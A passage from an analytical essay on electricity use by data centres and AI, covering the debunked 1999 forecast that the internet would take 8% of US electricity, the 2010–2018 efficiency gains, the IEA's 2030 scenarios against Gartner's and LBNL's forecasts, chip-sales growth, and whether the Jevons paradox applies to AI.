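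| Routers | 24 TWh | 5.2 TWh | Actual power instead of rated power |
| Manufacture | 29 TWh | 6 TWh | 300 kWh per PC, a fifth of Mills's figure |
| Total | 295 TWh | 36 TWh | |

Mills assumed that an ordinary large computer drew as much power as a supercomputer with about 500 processors, and treated the number of web sites as the number of servers. Rated power is typically two or three times what a machine actually draws. Estimates based on rated power were also too high in the GPU tests described earlier.

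The corrected total was also rough, since five sites per server was only an assumption, and the memo didn't address Mills's forecast. Mills had also cited a government survey in which computers in commercial buildings used the equivalent of 4% of the national electricity supply in 1995. But according to *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000), a fuller count in 2000 put all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, at about 3% of American electricity. National electricity sales also grew more slowly as the internet spread, by 2.1% a year after 1995 compared with 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995. Slower growth in other uses could have hidden the growth that Mills described, but only if the slowdown was large.

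The 8% figure spread anyway. Bryce, writing in Interactive Week, found it in investment bank reports and in a campaign speech by George W. Bush. NASEO (2026), an association of American state energy officials, contrasts Huber and Mills's forecast with a later estimate that data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010. Data centres are only part of what Huber and Mills meant by the digital economy, but for the forecast to come true, the rest would have had to use more than 20 times as much electricity as data centres did.

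### Eight years on almost the same electricity

The best evidence that computing can grow without using much more electricity comes from Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, 2020). They estimated that data centres worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%, while the number of compute instances rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. A compute instance is roughly one virtual machine, a share of a server that software treats as a separate computer.

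Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, lists the efficiency gains. The number of physical servers rose by 30%, so each instance needed a fifth as many servers, and PUE fell by a quarter. From these numbers, the electricity used by computing equipment for each server must have risen by about 9%:

6.5 (instances) × 0.2 (servers per instance) × 1.09 (electricity per server) × 0.75 (PUE) = 1.06

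Most of the saving therefore came from running five times as many instances on each server. Processors became faster, and operators put many customers' programs on one machine instead of giving each customer a separate, mostly idle one. Storage capacity grew 26-fold, but the energy per terabyte fell almost tenfold. An instance isn't a fixed amount of computing, so the 6.5-fold growth in instances is less exact than it looks.

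### Which savings can happen again

PUE can't fall below 1. If every data centre went from the 2025 average of 1.38 to the 1.09 that Google reports, their total electricity use would drop by 21%, a one-time saving. New AI sites are already at about 1.15, so lowering their PUE to 1 would save only 13%. The IEA notes that a site's PUE is largely set when it is built.

Sharing servers among more users can also save less than it once did, because conventional hosting made most of that change in the 2010s. Inference servers may still have idle capacity to share, but a chatbot can't delay its replies until night, when demand is lower.

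Leading AI chips have increased their computing per watt by 30–40% a year over the past decade, according to the IEA, although the gains are slowing. Software has improved faster. Research cited by the IEA found that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. However, some techniques, including lower numerical precision and larger batches, will eventually stop producing further gains.

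In 2020, Masanet and colleagues thought the available energy savings could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of computing, if companies and governments kept pursuing them. At the earlier rate of growth, computing would have doubled in about three years. The IEA's estimate for 2024 is 415 TWh, twice the 2018 figure. Differences in method between the two estimates may explain some of the increase, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

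### The IEA's four cases

The IEA doesn't give a single forecast. It models four cases:

| Case | What the agency assumes |
|---|---|
| Base | Server shipments follow industry projections, within the current limits on chips, grids and finance |
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, and suppliers and governments overcome the shortages |
| High Efficiency | Demand for AI and other services is the same as in the base case, but companies use smaller and more efficient models and move some work out of large data centres |
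| Headwinds | People adopt AI more slowly, profits disappoint, and local obstacles delay construction |

In the base case, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused sites account for about 465 TWh of that, up from roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Their use grows by about 25% a year, half the rate recorded in 2025. Data centres that the agency doesn't class as AI-focused add another 150 TWh, nearly a third of the total increase.

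The agency's April 2025 figures for 2035 ranged from about 700 TWh in the Headwinds case to about 1,700 TWh in Lift-Off, with about 1,200 TWh in the base case. In its 2026 update, it moved the near-term part of Lift-Off closer to the base case because of the supply limits described earlier. It also had the two lower cases fall below the base case later than before, because companies are investing heavily and AI agents are spreading. It thinks growth after 2030 could be higher than it expects.

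Some evidence supports Headwinds too. Companies that specialise in renting out AI servers more than doubled in market value between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. China's leaders have warned against building too many data centres, and many projects there have fallen through. Chip factories need helium, and the 2026 conflict in the Middle East temporarily cut off Qatar's supply, about a third of the world's.

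The High Efficiency case needs careful reading because answering a question on a phone or laptop instead of in a data centre reduces data-centre electricity use but may not reduce total electricity use. Without batching, the device could use more energy than the data centre to produce the same answer with the same model.

### Why other forecasts differ

Gartner expects data centres to use more than 1,200 TWh in 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *Global Data Centre Electricity Demand To Surge 26.4 Per Cent In 2026* (2026). This is higher than the IEA's forecast entirely because Gartner expects faster growth, about 22% a year instead of 14%. Its figure for 2025 is lower than the IEA's, at 447 TWh compared with 485.

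Much of that comes from AI. Gartner expects AI servers to use more electricity than conventional servers from 2027, while the IEA expects AI-focused sites to reach about half of the total only in 2030. The IEA bases its growth forecast on projected accelerator shipments, which rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. Gartner also says that the grid won't be able to supply all the data centres companies want to build. If so, some of its 1,200 TWh may be demand that the grid can't meet.

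Gartner's forecast of 290 gigawatts for 2030 must be closer to capacity than to average use. Running that much equipment at full power all year would take about 2,540 TWh, more than twice Gartner's own electricity forecast.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report projected that US data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh of electricity in 2028. The laboratory's newer estimate for 2026 is already 302 TWh. From there, use would have to grow by 39% a year to reach the top of the range but by only 4% a year to reach the bottom, which now looks too low unless construction nearly stops.

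### The first year of the 2025 forecast

The IEA reports that data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, "in line with IEA projections". Use has to grow by an average of 15% a year to rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 950 TWh in 2030, so growth in 2025 was slightly above the required average.

The 2025 estimate is a weak test of the IEA's forecasts. In the original Lift-Off case, electricity use triples by 2030, which requires growth of about 20% a year. At constant growth rates, use in 2025 would have been 476 TWh in the base case and 498 TWh in Lift-Off. The IEA's estimate of 485 TWh falls between them, and the two cases differ by less than the IEA's and Gartner's estimates for that year. The 485 TWh figure also comes from the IEA's own model. The cases would be much easier to tell apart after several more years of growth.

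### Efficiency against use

The IEA writes that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google's 33-fold reduction for its median prompt is consistent with that, but the general trends are slower. Better models give a 2.8-fold gain each year and better chips a 1.35-fold gain, for a combined factor of about 3.8. The rest has to come from batching, busier servers and a switch to smaller models, and those gains may not continue at the same rate.

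The average request can take more energy even if every kind of task becomes more efficient. Suppose all requests used to be for short answers, but one in ten is now an agent task that uses 100 times as much energy as a short answer. If each kind of task needs a quarter as much energy as before, the average becomes (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) ÷ 4, or about 2.7 times the old figure. More requests for video or long reasoning also raise the average. Agents also remove a limit on use, because they can keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer.

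Companies often use larger models than a task requires because they compete on quality and users expect the best. Actual savings are therefore smaller than those engineers could achieve.

### How fast the chips are growing

Chip sales are an early sign of future electricity use. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Hints of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

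Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI, for example, tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If chips become 35% more efficient each year and the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the electrical power those chips need grows about 1.85-fold a year.

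Five more years at that rate would multiply the power needed by each year's new chips by about 20. No forecast here comes close. In the IEA's base case, companies add around 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030. That is still more than the total for all the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, roughly estimated at 18 gigawatts. Every forecaster has to assume that growth in chip sales will slow, and much of their disagreement is about when.

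The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. With the same allowance for chip efficiency, the energy per unit of agent work fell by a factor of about 2.4, far less than tenfold. Epoch AI expects capacity growth to slow.

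Demand may absorb all of this. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power led people to use so much more of it. The increase in use that follows an efficiency gain is called the rebound effect. A small rebound cancels part of the saving. The Jevons paradox is the extreme case, in which total energy use rises.

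Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond to price. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, here written ε. If the price of an AI task falls in proportion to its energy, then:

total electricity ∝ (energy per task)^(1 − ε)

When energy and price per task both halve, the outcomes are:

| Elasticity ε | Number of tasks | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
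| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

Electricity use rises only if ε is greater than 1. The IEA thinks cheaper and better AI is already encouraging wider use in this way. Leading providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year. According to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, AI prices at a given level of performance are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history.

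If the average price people paid fell while revenue rose fivefold, use must have grown more than fivefold. If nothing else had changed, that would mean a price elasticity of demand above 1. But models also became much more capable, and many people would have started using them even at the old prices, so the figures are consistent with the Jevons paradox but don't confirm it.

A better test would be a price cut for a model that otherwise stayed the same. The provider could count tokens before and after the cut, and compare the change with that for a similar model whose price didn't change. AI companies have this data. Researchers would also need the energy per token to work out whether total electricity use rose.

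Huber and Mills made a similar argument in 1999, writing that demand for computing was growing much faster than its efficiency. Lovins replied that efficient screens, chips and servers were shifting the balance towards efficiency. From 2010 to 2018, the number of computing instances rose 6.5-fold and the energy used per instance fell about sixfold, so the two changes almost cancelled out. This supports Koomey's objection in 2000 that growth in information technology doesn't have to increase electricity use, but it doesn't show what will happen with AI, whose electricity use is already growing quickly.

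Another reply to the paradox is that some efficiency gains hardly affect the price. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for one kilowatt of AI equipment costs about $530 a year, compared with at least $8,000 a year for the equipment itself. Halving the electricity alone would cut the combined cost by only about 3%, too little to attract many new users. Better cooling should therefore save nearly as much electricity as engineers expect. But faster software also frees up expensive chips, so the rebound in use could be large.

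While chips are scarce, efficiency may not change electricity use much. If customers are waiting for capacity, an operator that halves the chip time per task will run twice as many tasks on the same machines. The longer-term effect depends on whether the extra revenue leads companies to buy more chips. A related weakness of the IEA's High Efficiency case is that it keeps demand for AI at the base-case level, even though greater efficiency would presumably make AI cheaper.

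AI could also change energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save about 3% of final energy consumption by then if companies adopted them widely. The two effects are similar in size, so it is unclear whether AI would raise or lower energy use in the rest of the economy.
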